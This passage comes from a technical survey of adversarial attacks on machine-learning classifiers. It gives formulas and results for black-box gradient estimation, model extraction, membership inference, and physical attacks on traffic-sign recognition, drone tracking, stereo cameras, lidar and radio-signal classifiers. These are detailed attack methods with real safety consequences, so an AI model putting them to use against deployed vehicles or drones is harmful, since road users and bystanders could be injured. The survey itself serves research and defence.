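∇ₓL ≈ (n/q) × the sum over q directions of {[L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h} · u

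where n is the number of inputs and each u has length 1. With 50 directions, a step takes 100 queries and twenty steps take 2,000. The estimate is crude. If the directions are perpendicular to one another, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically √(q/n), or about 0.13 here, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 a right angle. A small step along the estimate still raises the loss, but the attacker usually needs more steps than with the true gradient.

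### When the model returns only a label

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, note that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the final decision, without scores. A label provides no useful gradient, but it changes at the decision boundary, so label-based attacks search there.

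The Boundary Attack, the earliest well-known example, starts from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, this could be an ordinary photograph of the target class. The attack takes a random step along the boundary, then a small step towards the original image, and discards any move that loses the wanted label. The image gradually comes to resemble the original. This wastes many queries because the attack chooses each random step without using the results of earlier ones.

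Later attacks use the model's labels to measure f(θ), the distance from the original image to the nearest point in direction θ that has the label the attacker wants. A binary search finds this distance by halving an interval with each query, so ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its starting length. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest f.

Running a binary search for every trial direction would still be expensive. An attack called Sign-OPT avoids this by tilting the direction slightly, keeping the distance the same, and submitting one image. If the image has the wanted label, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction, and otherwise it is farther. Each query therefore gives the sign of a slope but not its size. Xu and colleagues derive how much this loses. For q perpendicular random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the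 true gradient of f is typically

√( (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / n )

For 50 directions and 3,072 inputs, the alignment is about 0.10, compared with 0.13 when the attacker also knows the sizes of the slopes. An attacker who sees only labels therefore loses about a fifth of the alignment and needs additional queries to find the boundary.

Xu and colleagues add momentum to this search and estimate the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. A second version also tests directions derived from surrogate models, which combines transfer with queries. They report that their methods need fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks.

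The hardest case is a targeted attack with labels alone. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the difficulty lies in finding any direction that leads to the target class. Its attack considers only directions that raise or lower each number in the image by the same amount. It chooses a direction by randomly altering a photograph of the target class (rotating or cropping it, for instance) and checking whether each number in the result is higher or lower than in the image under attack. One query tests the direction. Once a direction works, the attack reverses the change for blocks of numbers and keeps the reversals that shorten the distance to the decision boundary.

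Yuan and colleagues gave each attack a single photograph of the target class and measured success after different numbers of queries:

| Target model | L∞ limit | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Best earlier attack, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% | 35.5% |
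| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.03 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.3% |

The full budget of 5,000 queries is less than the 6,144 needed to estimate one gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture pixel by pixel. The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks because the limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 brightness steps out of 255, which are easy to see. Having more photographs helps the attacker a lot, and success on ImageNet rose to 77.4% with 30 photographs of the target class.

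Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure is too low for targeted attacks that see only the model's predicted labels. With 1,000 queries, GuidedRay, one such attack, fails on more than two-thirds of CIFAR-10 images.

### One perturbation for many inputs

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, which is impossible if the attacker cannot see the image in time. A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker computes it once, in advance, and adds it to everything. The task is to find a single δ such that

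label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) for most inputs x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers introduced a method that builds δ from a sample of images. It adds the current δ to each image in turn. If the label does not change, it computes the smallest extra perturbation that would change the label, adds this to δ, and scales the result back to the limit. It repeats this process over the sample until δ fools the model on a large enough share of the images. The final δ also works on most images outside the sample.

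A perturbation meant to work on many images can't be tailored to the details of any one, so it generally has to be stronger than a perturbation made for a single image. But the attacker needs no queries or computation at the moment of attack. This would suit someone who puts a patterned film over a camera lens without knowing what the camera will see, or a radio attacker who must transmit before knowing the signal.

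Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers' method needs a model's gradients, but the attacker can take them from a surrogate model. Vassilev and colleagues report that universal perturbations carry over between network architectures, which is further evidence that different networks have similar decision boundaries.

### Copying the model

With enough queries, an attacker can build a working copy of some models. Consider a linear classifier with n inputs that converts its score into a probability p with the logistic function. Every answer gives the attacker a linear equation:

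ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

There are n + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can find them all with n + 1 suitably chosen queries. For 3,072 inputs, that is 3,073 queries, about half as many as it takes to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel. Tramèr and co-workers demonstrated the first attacks of this kind on several online services, whose models included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks.

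Deep networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite results by Jagielski and co-workers that exact extraction is impossible, and that even finding a different network with the same outputs is computationally intractable in general. Exact extraction is impossible partly because different parameters can produce identical outputs. But an attacker rarely needs a perfect copy, because a network trained on the target's outputs may agree with it often enough to serve as a surrogate.

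Researchers evaded a commercial email protection system from Proofpoint by training a shadow model to imitate it and using what they learned from that model against the real system. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar sequence for radio, in which an attacker first infers how a spectrum-sensing classifier behaves and then attacks its inputs or training data.

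Some extraction attacks also use information from the hardware. Batina and co-workers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals emitted by the device running them.

### Was this record in the training set?

In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's answers to find out whether it was trained on a particular record. Even that fact can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on scans of patients with a rare disease, an attacker who finds out that a person's scan was used also learns that the person has the disease.

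The simplest attack relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on training examples. The attacker computes the record's loss from the model's scores and guesses that it was in the training set if

L(θ, x, y) < τ

A common choice for the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples. This test is unreliable for easy pictures, because a model will have a low loss on them whether or not it was trained on them.

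An attack called LiRA corrects for this by training several shadow models, some with the record and some without. It calculates φ = ln(p / (1 − p)) for each model, where p is the score for the correct class, and compares the target model's value with those of the two groups. Suppose φ averages 5 in models trained with the record and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the target model's φ is 6. If the values follow a normal distribution, this result is e^7.5, or about 1,800, times as likely for a model trained with the record as for one trained without it. For an easy picture, the two averages would be close together, so the test would rightly be inconclusive.

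An attacker usually has no interface for querying a radio-signal classifier. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*, consider a service provider that uses such a classifier to identify devices. The attacker listens to the spectrum, trains a surrogate classifier on what it observes, and uses the surrogate to infer whether the provider trained on a particular signal. The attacker and the provider receive different versions of each signal because it reaches them over different channels.

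The leaked information concerns the waveform, the device and the channel. In a system that authenticates devices, it could reveal which device to imitate and under what conditions. Shi and Sagduyu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning*, warn that an attacker could use the information to get past such authentication. They also report a defence that makes the inference less accurate.

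### Reconstructing the training data

Data reconstruction goes further and tries to recover the data itself. In the attack known as model inversion, the attacker starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly changes it to raise the score for one class:

x* = arg max over x of f_k(x, θ)

An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the gradient the attack needs from pairs of queries. In a face-recognition model, each class may be one person, so the image the attack produces can resemble that person's face.

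Vassilev and colleagues point out that model inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly recover the originals, so the term "reconstruction" can overstate what the attack achieves. A recognisable face is still a serious privacy leak, but for a class such as "cat" the result may reveal nothing about any individual picture.

Attacks that recover actual training examples need more than queries. Haim and co-workers reconstructed training data from the parameters of two-class classifiers, and later work extended this to more classes. An attack by Balle and co-workers assumes that the attacker already knows every training example except the one to be recovered. These attacks are possible partly because networks memorise some of their training data.

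### What do query limits and hidden scores prevent?

Hiding the scores stops an attacker from measuring the loss directly, solving equations for the parameters, or using the basic forms of membership inference. But an attacker can still carry out evasion and some forms of membership inference using only the labels. Xu and colleagues describe systems that depend on such secrecy as "security-through-obscurity".

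Query limits have a clearer effect on attacks that need many queries. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, allowing 500 queries instead of 5,000 reduced the success rate from 81.0% to 14.4%. The effect is weaker when the attacker can wait or open more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, a 5,000-query attack takes five days from one account or one day from five accounts. A service can also look for suspicious queries, such as thousands of nearly identical images, but the attacker can spread these across accounts too. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both measures.

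Neither measure is very effective against transfer attacks. An attacker with a good public surrogate submits only one image, which looks like any other customer's query, and a universal perturbation needs no trial queries either. Query limits also protect only models that stay on the owner's servers. Someone who buys a camera with a built-in classifier can test images on it as often as the hardware allows.

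## Do attacks on vision systems work on real objects and real products?

The attacks described so far set the numbers in a classifier's input directly. Someone attacking a car usually can't do that. They can put a sticker on a road sign, but the printer, the daylight and the moving camera each change the perturbation before it reaches the model.

### What happens to a perturbation in front of a camera

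*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main obstacles to attacking real objects. The distance and angle between the camera and a road sign change as a car approaches, and the light can change too. Printers cannot reproduce every colour exactly, and a camera may not register very faint changes. Most digital attacks alter the whole picture, but an attacker working on a physical object cannot control the background.

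Simple geometry shows the effect of distance. An object of width s at distance d covers

p = f · s / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 1,000, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. Suppose an attacker has computed a perturbation for a 224-by-224 picture of the sign, with changes of 8 brightness steps, and printed it on the sign. At 50 metres, each camera pixel averages a block of about 15 by 15 printed values. If those 225 values go up and down independently, the average change is typically 8/√225, or about half a brightness step. Real perturbations are less random than this and fade more slowly, but fine detail still disappears first.

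Kurakin and colleagues carried out the first physical test in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier. Some of the images still fooled it. The conditions were easy, though, with normal indoor lighting and the phone pointing roughly straight at the page.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment on six images with limits of 2 to 16 brightness steps. Printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, so the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack calculated the loss from the printed and photographed image, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These perturbations worked poorly on the original digital files because the attack had fitted them to the printer and camera.

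### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who does not know the exact viewing conditions can optimise over many possible ones. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation (EOT). Let T be a random change, such as a rotation or a drop in brightness, drawn from a range D of changes that the attacker expects. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that receives the target label t on average across that range:

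minimise over x′: E_{T∼D} [ L(θ, T(x′), t) + λ · d(T(x′), T(x)) ]

E is the average. The first term is the loss for the target label, and the second measures how different the altered image looks from the original after both go through the same change. λ sets how much that difference counts. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

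There are too many possible views to average over them all, so the attacker takes a sample. At each step, the program draws q changes at random, applies each to the current image, and averages the gradients:

gradient ≈ (1/q) × the sum over i = 1 … q of ∇_{x′} [ L(θ, Tᵢ(x′), t) + λ · d(Tᵢ(x′), Tᵢ(x)) ]

It then moves x′ a small step against this average and draws new changes. Alterations to x′ that help the attack from one angle but hurt it from another tend to cancel out.

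The same method works for solid objects. Here x is the texture (the colours on the object's surface), and T renders the object from a random viewpoint under random lighting. For a given viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so T(x) = Mx + b. The program can therefore multiply the gradient with respect to the picture by the transpose of M to get the gradient with respect to the texture.

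Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture meant to make InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, label it "rifle", and a baseball meant to pass for "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attackers knew the classifier's parameters. Making an attack work from a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. In simulation, the average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for 3D objects than for flat images.

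### Patches and the stop signs of 2017

Since faint changes survive so badly, many physical attacks limit the area of the perturbation rather than its strength. An adversarial patch replaces part of the picture completely:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

M is now a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on the patch. The attacker optimises p with EOT over different scenes, positions and sizes, so one patch can work in many pictures. Sharif and co-workers printed such patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. (A sign with written instructions for a vision-language model is also a visible object, but it works more like prompt injection.)

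Eykholt and colleagues produced the best-known example in 2017 by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. They first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed a mask over those places, shaped it to look like graffiti, and solved:

minimise over δ: λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E over photographs xᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t)

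The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. Tᵢ moves and turns the perturbation to match the sign in each image. For each colour in the perturbation, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies its distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so a printable colour adds nothing to the score.

The stickers made the classifier label the stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and knew its parameters. The classifier also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas an object detector would have to locate the sign itself.

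That difference led to a dispute the same year. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) took the sceptical view. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and co-workers first reported that realistic changes of view defeated physical attacks, and then that the stickered stop signs did not fool leading object detectors. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) had presented physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, though the method needed large perturbations. The early objection was therefore correct about those stickers but not about detectors in general.

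### Projected light, camera hardware and lidar

An attacker can also project a pattern, which leaves nothing on the object afterwards. *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, from the security company Kaspersky, describes tests in which a Mobileye driver-assistance system responded to projected images after about 125 milliseconds. A car at 60 km/h travels about two metres in that time. However, projection needs a suitable surface nearby and works poorly in bright daylight.

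*DoubleStar* (2021) shines two lights directly at a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views of the same scene. The lights create bright spots in the two images, and the software mistakes them for a single nearby object. The attack created false obstacles in two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense. *Adversarial camera stickers* puts a dotted sticker on the lens, which affects every image the camera takes. Other researchers have disturbed cameras with sound.

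Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. If a pulse returns after time τ, the object is at distance cτ/2, where c is the speed of light. An attacker who fires a pulse at the sensor with the right delay can therefore add a false point, and an extra 67 nanoseconds of delay places that point about 10 metres farther away. Attackers can also jam lidar, or shape an object so that the model reading the lidar data misses it. Pulse injection and jamming corrupt the measurement before any model receives it, so a more robust classifier does not remove the problem.

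### Traffic-sign recognition in four cars

For years, researchers tested traffic-sign attacks mainly on academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system and reported consistent results in real driving. Such tests were rare, however, and usually involved one vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

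They borrowed or rented four cars, which they call C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they do not identify the cars, but say they are four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 (all 2023), and Hyundai Tucson (2024). They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars with three attacks from earlier papers:

- RP2, a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method adapted to detectors
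- SIB, from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*
- FTE, from the 2022 paper *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*

These were transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues made each pattern with two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and ran each test three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car and sign | Attack and surrogate pairs that worked | Still remembered a hidden sign after 60 seconds |
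|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

The two pairs that worked, RP2 with Faster R-CNN and SIB with YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers. The original results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and worked on C2.

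The tests took place in easy conditions, with cars driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Three runs are also too few to distinguish a reliable attack from one that often works. None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, and different models from the same brand may use different software.

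### How remembering a sign changes the result

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object in memory for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

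Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose the approach contains m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. To create one, it needs to succeed only once:

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

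The number of stretches is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. At 25 mph, with d = 30 metres and t = 0.5 seconds, m is about five. A hiding attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each stretch would then succeed overall 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while an appearing attack that succeeds 20% of the time in each stretch would succeed overall 67% of the time.

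Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measurements of printed attacks on academic models. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. The corresponding figures for SIB were 87.1% and 45.1%. In transfer attacks, SIB's estimated success rate was 12.4% for the hiding version and 64.2% for the appearing version.

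The formulas treat each stretch as independent, but a pattern that fools a model at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 18 metres too. The calculation therefore probably somewhat overstates how hard hiding is and understates how hard appearing is. Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the cars. Every attack on C1 failed even though it did not remember signs, and the only car that any attack fooled, C2, did remember them. The attacks probably failed partly because they transferred poorly to the cars' unknown models.

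### An umbrella that draws in drones

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025; presented at NDSS 2026) attacks the feature that lets many consumer drones follow a person automatically. The tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone follows.

The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, and the drone responds as if the person had moved away. If the box is r times as tall as the umbrella, and the umbrella is λ times as tall as the person, a drone that started at distance d₀ stops at

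d = λ · r · d₀

With λ = 0.7 and r = 0.5, a drone that started 12 metres away would come to within 4.2 metres.

As the drone approaches, the umbrella looks larger and the camera picks up more detail, so a pattern optimised for one distance may stop working. Xie and colleagues therefore simulate the umbrella at a series of shorter distances and optimise one pattern to produce a small box at all of them. They also use EOT, tilting the simulated umbrella by up to 5 degrees, rotating it by up to 20 degrees, and varying the lighting and colours.

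The researchers first tested the umbrellas on tracking models whose parameters they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. With the multi-distance design, the drone came within half a metre in every run against both models, while the simpler patterns never brought it that close. The 100% success rate at 9 metres is less informative because the runs began 6 to 12 metres away, so some started within that range.

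For three commercial drones, whose software they did not know, they made ten real flights with each:

| Outcome | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DJI Neo | HoverAir X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 9 m, the range of a net gun | 60% | – | – |
| Within 6 m, close enough for a projected-light attack | 30% | – | – |
| Within 0.5 m, close enough to crash | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The Neo and the HoverAir follow a person from only about two metres away, so the first two thresholds do not apply to them. These rates are rough because each drone made only ten flights, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. But the effect is clear, because the drones flew towards the attacker and the DJI controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella. In demonstrations, the team caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and hit the HoverAir with the umbrella.

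Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern was simpler, without the multi-distance design, and looked like a standing person. In tests between academic trackers, simpler patterns like this also transferred better, with an average score of 13.1% against 4.0% for the multi-distance ones. The drones may therefore have mistaken a small human figure for a distant person, which is less surprising than responding to a pattern that people cannot interpret. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the poor transfer, and their most sophisticated design has so far worked only on models they could inspect.

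### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A stereo camera calculates distance from the small shift between an object's positions in its left and right images. Engineers call this shift the disparity. For two lenses a distance B apart,

depth = f · B / disparity

The software has to find the same point in both images, and a repeating pattern makes this ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose f is 700 pixels, B is 12 centimetres, and the back of a car is 10 metres away, so the correct disparity is 8.4 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the software's match is off by one stripe, the disparity comes out as 4.4 or 12.4 pixels, and the car appears to be 19.1 or 6.8 metres away.

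*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can control this error. The paper traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, both of which can affect the match the software chooses. With a ZED2 camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. The team also tested an Intel RealSense D435, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

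In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared closer than it was, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They also showed in simulation that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a collision from behind. Making an obstacle look farther away could be worse, since the vehicle might brake too late, but the driving test didn't demonstrate that error.

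This attacker needs no gradient, surrogate model or queries, so keeping the model's parameters secret offers little protection. Training a network on adversarial examples made with PGD would not address the cause either, because conventional algorithms with no learned parameters make the same mistake. The error can also happen without an attacker, because such patterns occur naturally, according to Sara Rampazzi, who led the research. The university gives the stripes of a fence as an example. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if they think an attack is unlikely.

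Other work also supports using repeating patterns. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identifies repeated blocks as one of the three most important features of an effective patch and uses them without optimising individual pixels. *DepthVanish* (2025) optimises its repeating textures. Its printed patches made a board look farther away, but the depth error was smaller than in digital tests.

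### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) distinguishes component failures, such as a wrong label in one video frame, from system failures, in which the whole vehicle acts wrongly, such as by driving through a stop sign or braking for nothing. Reports of high success rates can obscure this difference. Eykholt and colleagues' 84.8%, for example, is a share of frames. Wang and colleagues measured what a car displayed to its driver, which is closer to a system failure but still not a driving error. The drone and emergency-braking results are stronger evidence because the machines moved in response to the attack, but all these results come from researchers' tests, not from real adversaries.

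Critics of the early attacks argued that most errors should disappear before they affect a vehicle's driving, because the vehicle tracks objects over time and often combines several sensors rather than acting on single frames. The results of attacks that hide signs support this view. In C2 to C4, one correct detection lasting a second is enough for the car to store the sign, and nearly all of these attacks failed.

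But tracking can also prolong an error that an attacker has caused. A false sign stored by a car remains in its memory until the car passes the sign's location, and FlyTrap depends on the tracker continuing to follow the wrong target. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks on autonomous vehicles harder but does not stop carefully designed ones. Attackers can also evade checks for inconsistent movement. PercepGuard, which checks whether a tracked box changes as a box around a pedestrian should, raised an alarm for 60.7% of ordinary FlyTrap attacks. When Xie and colleagues included the box's proportions in their optimisation, the alarm rate fell to 2.8%.

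The effect of combining sensors depends on how the vehicle handles disagreements between them. Suppose an attack creates a false obstacle for the camera 30% of the time and for the lidar 10% of the time, independently. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If it brakes when either sensor does, the attack succeeds 37% of the time. Requiring agreement reduces false braking, but it also lets an attacker hide a real obstacle by fooling only one sensor. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' tests of a stereo-lidar model suggest that adding lidar does not automatically remove the stereo error, though one such model does not represent the full set of sensors in a production vehicle.

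Many cars may rely on the camera alone to read traffic signs. A lidar sensor can detect a sign but cannot easily read the number on it, and a digital map may be out of date. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 13 leading US car brands that offer sign recognition. For 12 of those brands, including all the ones they tested, they found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera.

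## How are radio-signal classifiers fooled, and how does this differ from images?

People can't recognize a signal by looking at a list of I/Q samples the way they can recognize a stop sign with stickers on it, so radio researchers limit a perturbation by its power instead of its visibility. Most of the attack algorithms come from work on images and are adapted to this limit.

### The standard test bed

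Much of the research uses RML2016.10a, a dataset of simulated radio recordings. It covers eight digital modulations (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, PAM4, QAM16, QAM64, CPFSK and GFSK) and three analogue ones (AM-DSB, AM-SSB and WBFM), with about 1,000 recordings of each modulation at each SNR level.

Digital signals in the dataset have eight samples per symbol, so a recording of 128 I/Q samples covers about 16 symbols. QAM64 has 64 possible combinations of amplitude and phase, and a recording can contain at most about a quarter of them. Telling QAM64 from QAM16 is therefore difficult even without an attacker.

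Attacks on radio-signal classifiers usually target VT-CNN2, a small network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) uses a version whose first layer slides 256 short filters along the I and Q values separately. The second layer has 80 filters that combine I with Q, the third has 256 units, and the last produces one score per modulation. This version has about 2.9 million parameters, nine-tenths of them in the third layer.

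### Power as the limit

The absolute size of an I/Q value means little, because it depends on how much the receiver amplifies the signal. What matters is how strong one signal is relative to another. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two ratios for attacks:

PSR = perturbation power / signal power

PNR = perturbation power / noise power = PSR × SNR

In decibels, the multiplication becomes an addition:

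PNR (dB) = PSR (dB) + SNR (dB)

Suppose the signal has a power of 100 units and the SNR is 10 dB, so the noise has a power of 10. A perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB also has a power of 10. Its PNR is −10 + 10 = 0 dB, so it is as strong as the noise. Its amplitude is about a third of the signal's, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude.

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if it has no more power than the noise (a PNR of 0 dB or less), since the receiver already receives that much random disturbance. Later papers often adopt this limit, but it allows large perturbations. A perturbation at 0 dB doubles the total power of the disturbance, and a receiver with a record of its usual noise level might detect the 3 dB rise. When the signal is weak, the limit also allows perturbations much stronger than the signal. At an SNR of −10 dB, a perturbation with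 a PNR of 0 dB has ten times the signal's power.

The recordings in RML2016.10a already contain noise, which complicates the calculation of the attacker's budget. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks in Radio Signal*, work out the largest allowed L2 size from the whole recording x:

ε = √( PNR · ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1) )

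Both ratios here are plain numbers, not decibels. The recording's power is the sum of signal and noise, so the noise accounts for 1/(SNR + 1) of it. In the example above, PNR is 1 and SNR is 10, so the perturbation may have an eleventh of the recording's energy.

A power limit also changes the best direction for a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by the same amount, which suits the L∞ limit common for images. Under a power limit, the attacker gains most by moving along the gradient itself, with larger changes where the slope is steeper. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, FGSM raises the loss by only about 80% as much for the same power, to a first approximation, and would need about 2 dB more power to match the gradient step.

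### Searching for the weakest perturbation

Sadeghi and Larsson's first attack assumes that the attacker knows the model and the exact recording. It looks for the wrong label that takes the least power to produce:

1. For a class k, compute the gradient of the loss for that label and divide it by its own length, which gives a direction d_k.
2. Set a lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the largest perturbation allowed.
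3. Classify x − ε·d_k, where ε is halfway between the two bounds. If the label is still correct, raise the lower bound to ε. If it is wrong, reduce the upper bound to ε.
4. Repeat step 3 until the bounds almost meet, and record the upper bound.
5. Do the same for every class, and use the direction that needed the smallest ε.

With ten halvings for each of the 11 classes, the attack takes 11 gradient calculations and about 110 classifications. An ordinary one-step attack uses all the power allowed, even when much less is enough.

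The label may become correct again as ε grows, in which case the search can miss a smaller perturbation that works. The search also follows a straight line for each class, so a method that recomputes the gradient along the way might need even less power.

Even so, this attack made VT-CNN2 mislabel every signal at a PNR of about 0 dB, at all three SNRs that Sadeghi and Larsson plotted. Accuracy fell considerably even when the perturbation was ten or more times weaker than the noise.

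### One perturbation for every signal

An attacker usually can't know a signal before it arrives, so Sadeghi and Larsson also built a universal perturbation. They take a random sample of N recordings, calculate the gradient of the loss for each one, and scale each gradient to length 1. The results, n₁ to n_N, are the directions in which each recording is most vulnerable. The attack then finds the single direction v that fits them best:

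v₁ = arg max over v of length 1 of the sum over i of (nᵢ · v)²

r = p_max · v₁

Here, v₁ is the first principal component of the gradients, and p_max is the largest L2 norm allowed. A singular value decomposition of the matrix of gradients gives v₁ directly.

Because of the square in the formula, v₁ and −v₁ are equally good solutions, but one may raise the loss on most recordings while the other lowers it. An attacker would have to test both.

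The method is fast because it needs only one gradient per recording. With 50 recordings, it took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the image method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers. It also fooled VT-CNN2 more often than the image method did. At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut the classifier's accuracy by half, while Gaussian noise of the same power did much less damage. A perturbation fitted to each signal is more effective, making every label wrong at the same PSR when the SNR is 10 dB.

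The attack still assumed that the attacker knows the model and that the perturbation lines up with the signal sample by sample. Sadeghi and Larsson removed the first assumption by computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a fully connected network with no convolutional layers. They removed the second by shifting the perturbation by a random number of samples and wrapping the end around to the beginning. The shifted perturbation from the surrogate reduced VT-CNN2's accuracy about as much as an aligned one computed with full knowledge of VT-CNN2.

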